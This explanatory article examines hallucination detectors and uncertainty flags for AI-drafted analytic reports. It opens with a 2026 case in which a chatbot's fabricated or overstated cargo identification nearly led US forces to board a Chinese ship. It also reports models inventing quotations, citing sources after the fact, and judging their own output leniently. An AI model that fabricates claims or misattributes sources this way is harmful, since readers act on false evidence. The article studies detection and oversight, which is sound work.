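# Uncertainty flags in machine-written analytic reports and their effect on source checking

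## Machine-written reports and the duty to check them

An analytic report presents evidence and a judgement on a question for a reader who has to act. Intelligence services write such reports for commanders and ministers, and banks write them for investors. Language models, which are programs that generate text from patterns in their training data, now draft many of these reports, and the analyst who once wrote them has to check the draft before anyone acts on it. Uncertainty flags are one attempt to make that check easier. A flag, or alert, is any mark or message that tells the reader a particular passage may be wrong. The analyst checks the report's claims, each of which is a single statement that a reader can compare with evidence on its own.

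### The ship report of spring 2026

According to an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military made plans to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed this for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

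Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) relays CNN's account of a false intelligence report that an analyst produced with a chatbot. The analyst, who worked for US Special Operations Command, entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into the chatbot, which combined open sources with classified signals intelligence from government databases and misidentified the cargo. Next, the analyst had AI rewrite this answer in the usual format of an intelligence report, and distributed the result. Officials did not examine the report closely until shortly before the planned boarding, when they learned of the chatbot's error and called off the operation.

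The passages in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) show that CNN's sources did not all vouch for the same facts. Four people described the plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two, and one other person, said military planes were in the air. A single source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war."

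The second use of AI added a format but no evidence. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, observes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Officials had to dig to find out that AI was involved, which suggests that the circulated text did not make it obvious.

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and the Pacific command and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. Accounts also differ slightly on which command was involved. Ynet placed the analyst at Special Operations Command and said the underlying information came from its Pacific branch in Hawaii, whereas three US senators later attributed the dissemination to the Pacific branch itself. The available accounts do not say whether the chatbot displayed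 any warning, whether its answer linked to the manifest or any other source, or whether the analyst went back to the manifest after reading the answer. A false claim went from a chatbot through an analyst and up a chain of command before anyone compared it with the evidence, but without those details the episode cannot count for or against flags.

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* cites CNN's sources as saying that errors like this one had happened before and that the services have no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection.

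### How a model drafts a report

A language model by itself can draw only on its training data, which will not include last night's signals intelligence or this morning's company filing. Drafting tools therefore add a search step, an approach engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. The software cuts a collection of documents into short passages and indexes them. When the analyst types a question, a search program ranks the passages by how closely they match it and copies the best ones into the model's input, along with instructions about length and format. The model then generates the draft one fragment of a word at a time, each a likely continuation of the question, the passages and the draft so far. Ynet's description of a chatbot that combined open sources with government databases fits this pattern, though nobody has published that tool's design.

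Errors can enter at each step. The search may miss the one document that matters, or return a document about another ship with the same name. Nothing forces the model's sentences to agree with the retrieved passages, and where the passages leave a gap, the model fills it with plausible text that reads as fluently as the rest. In some tools the model generates the reference together with the sentence, and in others a separate program attaches the closest passage afterwards. A numbered reference therefore does not show that anyone has compared the sentence with the document.

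A second pass, like the one the analyst used for formatting, often works from the first answer rather than the documents. Any mistake in that answer carries over, and doubts it expressed may disappear if the format has no place for them.

### What the American standards require

American intelligence agencies had rules for sourcing and expressing uncertainty long before they had chatbots. The main one is Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, set out the standards in 2007 and revised them in January 2015. The directive contains five general standards, the last of which includes nine rules of tradecraft.

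Several of the nine standards are relevant to machine-written drafts. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, including how accurate, complete and current the information is and whether someone may have planted it. They must state how uncertain their major judgements are and explain why, for example because the information is old or thin. They must also distinguish underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. On the available accounts, the claim about the Chinese ship failed this last requirement, because software had inferred it from a manifest and other material but it reached commanders looking like a reported fact. ODNI also requires analysts to assess plausible alternative explanations, especially where an unlikely event would have large consequences. Weapons parts on a foreign ship in wartime seem to be such a case.

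For likelihood, ODNI prescribes a vocabulary. Analysts choose one of two sets of terms and should not mix them.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
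| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Likelihood describes how probable an event is. Confidence, in ODNI's usage, describes the strength of the evidence and logic behind a judgement, and analysts may not state both in the same sentence. A machine-generated flag indicates the chance that a claim in the draft is wrong, which does not mean that the event is improbable. For example, "the ship will probably dock on Friday" may match its source exactly and need no flag, however uncertain the docking, while "the ship docked on Tuesday" may be invented even though it expresses no doubt.

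ODNI's companion directive on citations, ICD 206 (*Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*), requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a specific part of the analysis depends on one. The endnote must identify the document clearly enough for a reader to find and retrieve it, with a page number where there is one. It should also point to the most original source in usable form, so citing a chatbot's summary of a manifest is a poor substitute for citing the manifest itself. ODNI also told the agencies to build a way to give readers electronic access to cited material.

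ICD 206 leaves two gaps. First, ODNI wrote it for a reader who "chooses to consult the source report directly"; it requires analysts to make checking possible but doesn't require recipients to check. Second, in a crisis, or for time-sensitive or unit-level military operations, an agency may issue a report without full sourcing as long as it reissues the report with the sources within 30 days. A boarding party could therefore have acted on the report well before the sources arrived.

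It is unclear from the press accounts whether either directive applied to the analyst's report in the ship case. ICD 203 applies to the intelligence community, while ICD 206 applies only to the types of product that each agency designates. The 2015 text of ICD 203 contains no separate rule for machine-drafted text. Schuler, again following CNN, writes that different organisations within the military use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output.

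Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, want a stricter standard than ICD 203. In a letter that IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes, they asked for inspectors general to investigate and wrote that tradecraft standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". ICD 203 requires only the most accurate judgements possible on the information available, which an analyst can achieve. No sourcing rule can guarantee zero errors, and neither can a detector, the software that flags passages by scoring them for likely error.

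### Five kinds of error

Different kinds of error call for different checks. Suppose a harbour inspector writes this note: "Opened two of forty crates. Both held pump housings. Shipping agent, who has not seen the cargo, says it is for a waterworks." A model drafting a report from the note could go wrong in at least these ways.

| Error | Sentence in the draft | The fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated fact | "The crew kept one hold locked." | No document mentions a locked hold. |
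| Wrong attribution | "The inspector says the cargo is for a waterworks." | The shipping agent said it. |
| Overstated inference | "The ship is carrying forty crates of pump housings." | The inspector opened two crates. |
| Dropped caveat | "The shipping agent says the cargo is for a waterworks." | The agent has not seen the cargo. |
| False source | "A customs bulletin of 4 May lists forty crates." | No such bulletin exists. |

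A false source can be the easiest error to expose, since an attempt to open the bulletin fails at once. It is harder to expose when the reference leads to a real but unrelated document. A reader can catch the wrong attribution and the overstated inference by opening the note and reading it carefully. The dropped caveat is harder to catch because every word of the draft sentence is true. A reader who looks for a match will find one, and a link that highlights only the matching words may leave out the crucial clause. No passage contradicts the claim about the locked hold, so to show that it was invented, someone has to search all the documents and find no support for it.

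Because the true cargo is unknown, the published facts do not show which of these faults produced the claim that the Chinese ship carried nuclear cargo. The Maritime Executive reports that the chatbot "made up a conclusion", which would make the claim a fabrication. But if the manifest listed ambiguous industrial equipment, the fault may have been an overstated inference. The difference matters in practice because the analyst could have seen from the manifest how little supported an overstated inference.

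A draft can also mislead while reproducing its source exactly, a problem that does not fit the table. The senators' letter also refers to public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, in Iran. IANS notes that the senators' material does not independently establish what happened there. If the reports are right, comparing the platform's output with its own data would have shown no discrepancy, and only a check against a newer source would have been useful.

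### Verification, overreliance and automation bias

Verification means comparing a claim with evidence outside the model's own text. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure does not count, and neither does rereading the draft for consistency, since invented claims are often consistent with the rest of the text. The officials who went back to the intelligence behind the ship report were verifying it while a boarding party was getting ready.

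Overreliance means accepting a wrong claim from a model, whatever the reason. A conscientious analyst who accepts such a claim after misreading the right document has over-relied as much as one who never opened it. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself.

Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person follows bad output, as the analyst did in passing on the chatbot's identification of the cargo. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the system did not mark it. For example, if a draft contains five wrong claims and the software flags three, an analyst might carefully check and correct those three and approve the rest unread. The other two errors would then go out under the analyst's name, partly because the flags made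 unmarked passages seem already checked. Without flags, the same analyst might have read the whole draft with mild suspicion and caught one of those two, or might have caught none of the five. Flags can therefore reduce errors of commission while increasing errors of omission, and a designer cannot work out the net effect by reasoning alone.

Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which people who used language models spent less and less time examining the results, and relied on the model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". On Defense One's summary, missing information is only part of the problem. A flag marks a claim as possibly wrong, which can help readers who would act on that doubt once alerted to it, but it has much less to offer readers who already have the doubt and defer to the model anyway.

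### Flags, explanations and source links

Software can help an analyst check a report in three ways, which designers often combine. A bare flag marks where to look, for example with an amber underline beneath the draft sentence about forty crates of pump housings. An error explanation is a sentence saying what may be wrong with a passage and why, such as "The inspector opened only two of the forty crates," so that the analyst knows what to look for. A source link opens the cited document, in this case the inspector's note, ideally at the supporting passage.

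A hedge is weaker than an explanation because it expresses doubt without giving the cause, as in "I'm not sure, but the ship may be carrying forty crates of pump housings." The reader can't tell whether to count crates, question the inspector or look for another document. ICD 203 requires analysts to explain the basis of their uncertainty, so a hedge like this would be poor tradecraft from a human analyst.

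An explanation also comes from software and may be as wrong as the draft. A reader who accepts "only two of the forty crates" without opening the note has replaced one unverified statement with another. Of these aids, only the source link gives the reader outside evidence, and only if the reader clicks it and it leads to the right place.

All of them share a weakness, as the ship report shows. Flags usually exist only in the program the analyst works in. If the analyst copies the text into a standard format, or asks a model to do it, the underlining and links may be lost, and the commander won't see them. ICD 206-style endnotes survive because they are part of the report. Neither ICD 203 nor ICD 206 has a comparable rule requiring analysts to pass on a machine's warning.

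### Four outcomes

Researchers test these aids on volunteers or professional analysts and measure four outcomes. Eye trackers or questions afterwards can show whether readers noticed a flag, and software logs show whether they opened a source. Researchers also ask readers to mark or correct the wrong claims, to measure whether they find errors, and compare their final answers with the right ones to measure their judgement.

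An early outcome, such as noticing a flag, can be a misleading sign of later ones, such as finding the error. Suppose readers notice 90% of the flags on wrong claims, open the source for half of the flags they notice, and recognise the error in 40% of the sources they open. They would then find 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 18% of the flagged errors this way. A study that measured only noticing would report a success rate of 90%, and a study that counted clicks would report 45%.

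A reader's accuracy is also poor evidence that the reader checked any sources. Suppose a draft contains 100 claims, five of them wrong, and the software flags ten, including four of the wrong ones. One reader accepts every claim and is right about 95. A second reader rejects all ten flagged claims and accepts the rest. This reader is right about 93, having rejected six good claims and accepted the one error the software missed. The second reader is less accurate but keeps four false claims out of the report, while the first keeps out none. If one of those four reported a cargo of nuclear components, keeping it out matters more than two percentage points of accuracy. Neither reader opened a source or could say what was wrong with any claim.

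Finding an error is also neither necessary nor sufficient for judging correctly. Suppose a financial analyst checks a draft that says a company's sales grew by 12%, and finds in the annual report that the figure belongs to one small division. The analyst corrects the number but keeps the recommendation to buy that was based on it. A colleague who never notices the mistake may still advise against buying because of the company's debts.

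## How software decides which passages to flag

A detector scores each passage in a draft and flags those whose scores cross a threshold. The score can come from four kinds of signal about the model: how probable its words were, whether it repeats a claim when prompted again, the confidence it reports, and its internal activations. The score can also come from comparing the draft with the document it cites.

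An invented example can illustrate all five methods. A model working from the harbour inspector's note drafts the sentence "The ship's forty crates hold pump housings bound for the Harrowport waterworks." Each of its three claims has a fault. The inspector opened only two of the crates. Only the shipping agent, who has not seen the cargo, mentioned a waterworks. No document mentions Harrowport. The scores given below for this sentence are also invented.

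### Token probability

At each step in drafting, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The detector takes as its input the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually produced. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, turn these into a score for each word by averaging the logarithms of its token probabilities:

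word uncertainty = 1 − exp[(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n]

Averaging keeps a word from looking doubtful merely because it has many tokens. Suppose "Harrowport" consists of "Harrow", with a probability of 0.04, and "port", with 0.64. The exponential of the averaged logarithm is √(0.04 × 0.64) = 0.16, so the word's uncertainty is 0.84. "Forty", which the model could copy from the note, has a probability of 0.97 and an uncertainty of 0.03. With a threshold of 0.5, the software flags "Harrowport" and leaves "forty" unflagged. It also flags "bound", whose probability is only 0.45 because "destined" or "meant" would have fit just as well.

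That false alarm is typical, because a low probability may mean that several facts were plausible or only that several wordings were. The method can also miss errors, since a false word can be highly probable.

How useful token probabilities are also depends on the model. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared many detectors on machine-written biographies. The average token probability of a whole biography correlated with its factual accuracy at about 0.5 for two GPT models, but at only 0.03 for two Gemini models. The interface for a fifth model, from the Llama family, did not supply token probabilities.

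### Disagreement among repeated answers

A model's well-supported answers usually stay the same when a question is repeated, while its arbitrary guesses tend to change. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call arbitrary errors confabulations. In one of their examples, a model asked repeatedly about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one.

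Comparing the answers word for word would not work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Semantic entropy measures disagreement in meaning instead. The software samples several answers and puts two of them in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true while the other was false. It then computes

SE = −Σ P(Cᵢ) log P(Cᵢ)

where P(Cᵢ) is the probability that an answer falls in group i. If the model's token probabilities are not available, the share of sampled answers in each group can stand in for P(Cᵢ), and Farquhar and colleagues found that this "discrete" version performed about as well. The entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more groups.

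A long text needs extra steps, because a second draft of a report may simply cover different facts. The software splits the text into claims, and a model writes questions to which each claim would be an answer. The original model then answers every question three more times, and the software averages the entropy over the questions. For the last claim in the example, a question might be "Which waterworks are the pump housings for?" Suppose the original claim and the three new answers give Harrowport twice, Melby once and Calder once. With natural logarithms,

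SE = −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.25 log 0.25 + 0.25 log 0.25) = 1.04

The maximum entropy for four answers is 1.39, so the software flags the place name. When asked what the forty crates hold, the model answers "pump housings" every time, so the entropy is zero and the software does not flag that claim. It also no longer flags "bound" by mistake, because a change of wording does not create a new group.

The software can group answers incorrectly. In another example from Farquhar and colleagues, it separated answers that gave a full date from answers that gave only the year, and so marked a correct answer as doubtful. A more serious limitation, which they acknowledge, is that the method does not help with errors a model makes consistently.

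Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Farquhar and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy on sentence-length answers, compared with 0.691 for a version that ignores meaning.

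The extra steps used for long texts may not be worthwhile. Bouchard and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which the software generates ten more answers to the original prompt and averages the probability that each one entails the claim. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, the best method had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80, and the simple method was always the best or within 0.01 of it. Methods that turn each claim into a question had AUROCs of only about 0.56 to 0.65, partly because many small claims make poor questions. For example, "Katherine Ryan was an actor" might become "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but Ryan is also a comedian and a writer, so varied answers do not indicate an error.

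The scores in that study were better at ranking claims than at estimating the chance of error. Calibration was moderate at best, so claims scored 0.8 were not necessarily right 80% of the time.

### Self-reported confidence

Software can also give the model the draft and ask it to rate its confidence, either as a percentage or as a phrase such as "very likely". *SeSE* (2025) is one of several studies that use this method as a baseline. It compares two versions, one in which the model rates each claim as it lists it and one in which the model rates all the claims after the software has extracted them. The method needs no separate computation, so it uses little computing power and works with any chatbot.

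A model's self-reported confidence can be unreliable because the rating is generated text, like the rest of the draft, and nothing forces it to match how often the model is right. Villavicencio and colleagues note that current methods often remain overconfident when the answer is wrong. In the comparison by Bouchard and colleagues, self-reported confidence did better than the question-based methods but worse than the best ones. Farquhar and colleagues tested a related method, in which the model is shown several of its own answers and the software measures the probability that it labels the main one "True". This method had an AUROC of 0.698.

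When prompted for its confidence in the Harrowport sentence, the model might output 90%, and the software would not flag the sentence. Because that one number covers three claims, a reader could not tell which claims the remaining 10% of doubt applies to.

### Probes

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, the token's activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict from these numbers whether the token belongs to an error. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, compute

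pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the list of activations for token i in a layer near the end of the model. Training determines the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The score of a name, date or citation is the highest score among its tokens, because the error may be only in the last digits of a phrase like "born in 2002".

The probe needs labelled examples for training. Obeso and colleagues had a Claude model search the web and mark which names, dates and other entities in generated texts had support. A human who rechecked 50 of them agreed on 84%. When the researchers planted known errors, the labelling system found 81% of them but also marked 16% of the unaltered entities as wrong. These labelling errors affect both the probes' training and their measured accuracy.

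On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B to fact-seeking prompts from the LongFact dataset, the simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87. A version that also adjusts the model's weights reached 0.90, while semantic entropy scored 0.71. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the better probe found 72% of the invented entities, which the researchers consider insufficient for high-stakes use.

Detectors score higher on short answers, which can mislead a buyer. *HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.928 for another detector based on activations, tested on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. Obeso and colleagues' better probe scored 0.98 on the same set. Their probes trained only on short answers fell about 0.10 behind when judging long ones.

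In the example, a probe would probably flag "Harrowport", an invented name, and pass "forty", a number that appears in the note. The claim about the forty crates states a false relation between real things and contradicts a document supplied to the model. Obeso and colleagues did not design their probes to catch either kind of error.

Analysts usually cannot access a commercial chatbot's activations, but they can run a probe on an open model that reads the chatbot's text. In tests on other models' output, the AUROC typically fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. Such a probe measures the state of the open model, not of the chatbot that wrote the draft.

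What a probe has learned is also uncertain. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied a web agent, a model that operates websites by clicking and typing. They gave the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a list of the actions possible on each page, and 32.6% of the 2,071 actions it generated were not on the list. A probe predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.80 before the model generated the first token of its answer.

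The researchers then steered the model by shifting its activations along a direction that a probe had learned. Steering corrected 85% of the invalid actions and made 7% of the valid ones invalid. But when they listed the actions in numbered markdown instead of JSON, a structured data format, the probes became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect. The learned direction evidently reflected the layout of the prompt as well as the error. Like the agent, a drafting tool has source material in its input and can generate something that is not there. If the result carries over, a new report template could weaken the flags without anyone noticing, though the evidence so far comes from one small model and one task.

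Other researchers have adapted internal signals to sourced text. *CORTEX* (2026) compares a model's activations with and without the retrieved documents, on the theory that the documents should influence well-founded tokens more. *FACTUM* (2026) uses signals from inside the model as it generates a citation. These methods come closer to measuring whether a source supports a claim, which is what an analyst cares about, but a source can influence a claim without supporting it. For example, the note strongly influenced the word "forty", but the claim about forty crates does not follow from it.

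### Comparison with the cited source

The fifth signal comes from comparing a claim with the document it cites. The simplest form, quote matching, checks whether a quotation appears in the document. *ResearchQA* (2026) tests a tool that requires the model to attach a quotation to each claim, then searches for that quotation in the cited paper after standardizing the formatting. This catches invented quotations, but it would find nothing wrong with the Harrowport sentence if the model attached "Both held pump housings" and "it is for a waterworks", because both phrases appear in the note.

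Entailment is a stricter test, which checks whether the claim must be true if the document is true. The software runs this test with either a small model trained for it or a general language model given instructions. *Dr.Credit* (2026) has the model split a claim into its factual propositions and look for direct support for each. A source that covers only a company's launch in 2024 does not fully support the claim that the company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million. *CompareDR* (2026) has a separate verdict, "partial", for such cases.

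The verdicts can also produce a score for a whole report. *Wyvern* (2026) uses two. Citation recall is the share of claims that their cited references, taken together, support:

citation recall = Σ f(cᵢ, Rᵢ) / N

where N is the number of claims, Rᵢ is the set of references for claim cᵢ, and f is 1 if they support it and 0 if not. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to supporting a claim. A citation counts if it supports the claim alone, or if the other references would not be enough without it. These scores help a buyer compare tools, but an analyst with one draft needs the separate verdicts.

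An entailment detector should flag all three claims in the example. A lenient one might accept the first, because the note mentions forty crates and pump housings within a few words of each other.

The method fails if the software checks the wrong part of a document. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) warns that cutting a long document short can silently remove the evidence for a claim. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, found that checking only the opening of each cited passage made the number of unsupported citations appear several times higher.

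### Where the signals disagree

| Signal | All forty crates hold pump housings | The housings are for a waterworks | It is the Harrowport waterworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | pass | pass | flag |
| Repeated answers | pass | pass | flag |
| Self-reported confidence | pass | pass | pass |
| Probe | pass | pass | flag |
| Quote matching | pass | pass | pass |
| Entailment | flag | flag | flag |

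The first four signals reflect the state of the model and can show that it had little basis for choosing "Harrowport" over another name. Comparison with the source tests whether a particular document supports a particular sentence. An entailment flag, which comes from this comparison, is therefore a reason to reread the note, whereas a flag based on token probability does not imply that the problem is in the note.

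Neither kind of signal measures whether a claim is true. Suppose the inspector later opens the other 38 crates and finds pump housings in all of them. The claim about the forty crates was true all along, yet the entailment detector correctly flagged it as unsupported by the note. Or suppose the inspector had mistaken valve casings for pump housings. The careful sentence "The two crates that the inspector opened held pump housings" could then pass every test and be false.

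Goo and colleagues tested how far support and correctness can diverge. They applied an entailment detector to 843 items from PubMedQA, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about the conclusions of medical studies. The detector's verdicts agreed with the right answers hardly more than chance (a kappa of 0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They expected this, since the detector was meant to judge whether a passage supports a claim.

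### Accuracy on long, sourced text

Most of the accuracy figures for the model-state signals come from text that models wrote without source documents. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the source passages because models given them made too few mistakes to study. Analytic reports are written from sources, and the evidence about detectors on that kind of text is less encouraging.

Goo and colleagues compared five entailment detectors on 208 pairs of claims and passages from SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims that humans had labelled as supported or not. They report recall and specificity for supported claims, which are converted below into sensitivity and false-alarm rates.

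| Detector | Unsupported claims flagged (sensitivity) | Supported claims flagged (false-alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 54% | 10% |
| OpenScholar's detector | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% |
| RAGAS | 96% | 70% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 97% | 75% |

AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa give continuous scores and separate good claims from bad about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. They use different cutoffs for flagging a claim, so they differ in how many errors they miss and how many false alarms they raise. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might do better.

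Because SciFact claims are short, the team also ran the same detectors on longer, cited research answers by four open models, some of which worked inside the literature-review systems OpenScholar and PaperQA2. The share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the detector. The SciFact rates evidently do not carry over to these answers, because a detector that wrongly rejected 75% of good citations would have flagged at least three quarters of all citations, and DeBERTa flagged at most 18%.

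The detectors also flagged different passages. In a sample of 300 cited sentences, between 60% and 80% of the citations flagged by one detector passed another's check. Two analysts who checked the same draft with different detectors could therefore see largely different sets of flags.

The share of errors a threshold catches also depends on how hard they are to detect. Goo and colleagues set a threshold at which AttrScore caught 90% of unsupported pairs they had made by pairing claims with the wrong passages from the same research papers. The same threshold caught only 37% of SciFact's human-labelled unsupported claims. Realistic bad citations are harder to detect because the passage is on the right topic but doesn't establish the point. Resetting the threshold on realistic examples restored the catch rate but sent more passages to human reviewers.

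Long source texts make errors even harder to detect. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a benchmark with long source texts, and compares five detectors on it and on earlier benchmarks. It reports F1, a score that combines sensitivity and precision. No detector reached 0.7 on errors that models had made naturally. A detector with an F1 of 0.7 might miss three in ten errors and be wrong in three of every ten flags. When the source text exceeded 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, F1 fell by 0.09 to 0.23. Many of the filings and cables behind an analytic report are longer than that.

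A flag also has to mark the right words. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) tests detectors that mark the exact words that are wrong in answers based on documents, code and the output of software tools. Its own detector scored 0.689 on F1, a measure of how well the marked words match the true errors, and an earlier detector scored 0.642. The new detector's score dropped to 0.602 on answers by coding agents, where the source material is long and some errors come from misunderstanding what the user wanted. Because these studies use different texts, definitions of error and units of scoring, their figures cannot be combined into one accuracy rate that an analyst could rely on.

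### What detectors miss

Suppose the model's training data contain dozens of news stories about pumps for the Harrowport waterworks. The model might then produce "Harrowport" with high probability in every run and report 95% confidence. Token probability, repeated answers and self-report would all miss the error. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) lists such confident errors as a standard failure of uncertainty-based detectors and recommends combining different methods. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines token probabilities with semantic entropy, which helps when the model repeats a wrong meaning but gives its wording low probability. Errors that are both consistent and confident remain hard to identify. An entailment detector could still catch the Harrowport error, because the note does not mention Harrowport.

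Entailment is less dependable for errors that involve the source itself. Software can look up whether a cited document exists, but a real document may not support the claim it is cited for. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), models answered open biomedical research questions, and almost all their citations were to real papers or trials. A model acting as judge rated only 37.4% of the 4,649 real citations as fully supporting the claims attached to them, 46.7% as partially supporting them, and 15.9% as leading to the wrong paper.

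The software may also be unable to distinguish an invented source from an inaccessible one. *CompareDR* instructs its judge not to treat a failure to obtain a document as contradiction. This is fair to an author who cites a paywalled paper, but an invented customs bulletin would get the same "insufficient material" verdict. A forged bulletin planted where the software can find it is a worse problem. *Dr.Credit* instructs its judge to disregard the authority of the source, so a claim that matched the forgery would pass.

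A cited document can support a claim even if the model did not draw the claim from it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that up to 57% of citations in retrieval-based answers are "post-rationalized", meaning that the model generates a statement from its training data and then cites a document that looks similar. An entailment detector will pass such a citation if the document happens to agree with the claim. This does no harm for that claim, but the reader may wrongly conclude that the whole draft was based on its sources.

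The errors most relevant to analytic reports may be errors of interpretation. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave the commercial tools ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM a task like a reporter's. They collected 300 documents about the legal fight over TikTok in the United States, half of them news articles and most of the rest legal papers. They asked each tool five questions, from very broad to very specific, supplying 10, 100 or 300 documents at a time, though ChatGPT could not take 300. One of the researchers checked the 40 answers sentence by sentence.

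Twelve answers, or 30%, contained at least one error. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers. Most errors were claims that went beyond the documents. The tools described an article as "written for a general audience" without any basis in the text, presented a senator's opinion at a hearing as a fact about TikTok, and made tentative statements definite. Few errors were invented names or numbers, although several quotations were fabricated.

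The study covers one topic and 40 answers with one annotator, so it cannot establish error rates, and the tools date from summer 2025. Its description of the errors is more useful. An overstated interpretation contains no strange name for a probe to detect, and its ordinary wording may well have high token probabilities. Quote matching does not help if the quotation is accurate but the conclusion drawn from it is not. An entailment detector has the best chance of catching the error, but the senator's words are in the document, and a lenient detector may count them as support for the bare assertion. Hagar and colleagues did not run detectors on their answers, so it is unknown how many of these errors software would have caught.

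Even a perfect entailment detector can miss a dropped caveat. "The shipping agent says the cargo is for a waterworks" follows from the inspector's note, even though it omits the clause saying that the agent had not seen the cargo. A designer could require the claim to entail the source as well, but then the software would flag every summary, since all summaries leave something out. Deciding which omissions matter requires judging what the reader will do with the report. The judge's prompt in *CompareDR* includes an instruction to preserve "all conditions, scale, dates, denominator and qualifications", which may help with limits on a claim's scope, but the judge probably would not catch a missing remark about a witness's reliability.

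Finally, the same model may both write the draft and check it. If training left it with a false belief about Harrowport, or a habit of reading "two of forty" as "forty", it can repeat the mistake when checking. Goo and colleagues cite earlier work on self-preference, the tendency of model judges to favour their own output. The audit in *OpenBioRQ* provides weak evidence of this. Its GLM judge was stricter than its Opus judge on citations by two other companies' models, but more lenient on those by GLM-5.1, finding 56.7% of them wrong while Opus found 64.9% wrong. The evidence is weak because there were only 97 citations from GLM-5.1, so the difference is about eight citations.

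Using a different model as the checker is a sensible precaution, but it does not guarantee independence, because models learn from much of the same text. Goo and colleagues point out that a majority vote among several detectors does not solve the problem either, because agreement among detectors cannot replace a comparison with human labels.

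## False alarms, missed errors and the choice of threshold

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more wrong claims but also flags more correct ones. The best setting depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm a missed error would do. It also depends on the reader, because flags can change how carefully someone reads the rest of the report.

### A report with 200 claims

In an illustrative example, a report contains 200 claims, 10 of them wrong. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 flags 8 of the 10 wrong claims and 19 of the 190 correct ones.

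| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Correct claims | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

Of the 27 flagged claims, 8 are wrong, a precision of about 30%. A reader who checks every flag will therefore find nothing wrong about seven times in ten. Two of the 173 unflagged claims are also wrong, so an unflagged claim has a 1.2% chance of being wrong, compared with 5% for a claim picked at random from the whole report.

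Low precision does not necessarily mean that the detector is bad. If s is the sensitivity, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of claims that are wrong, then

precision = s·p / [s·p + f·(1 − p)]

The same detector would have a precision of 67% in a draft where 20% of the claims were wrong, but only 14% where 2% were. As drafting models improve, a larger share of the flags from an unchanged detector will be false alarms.

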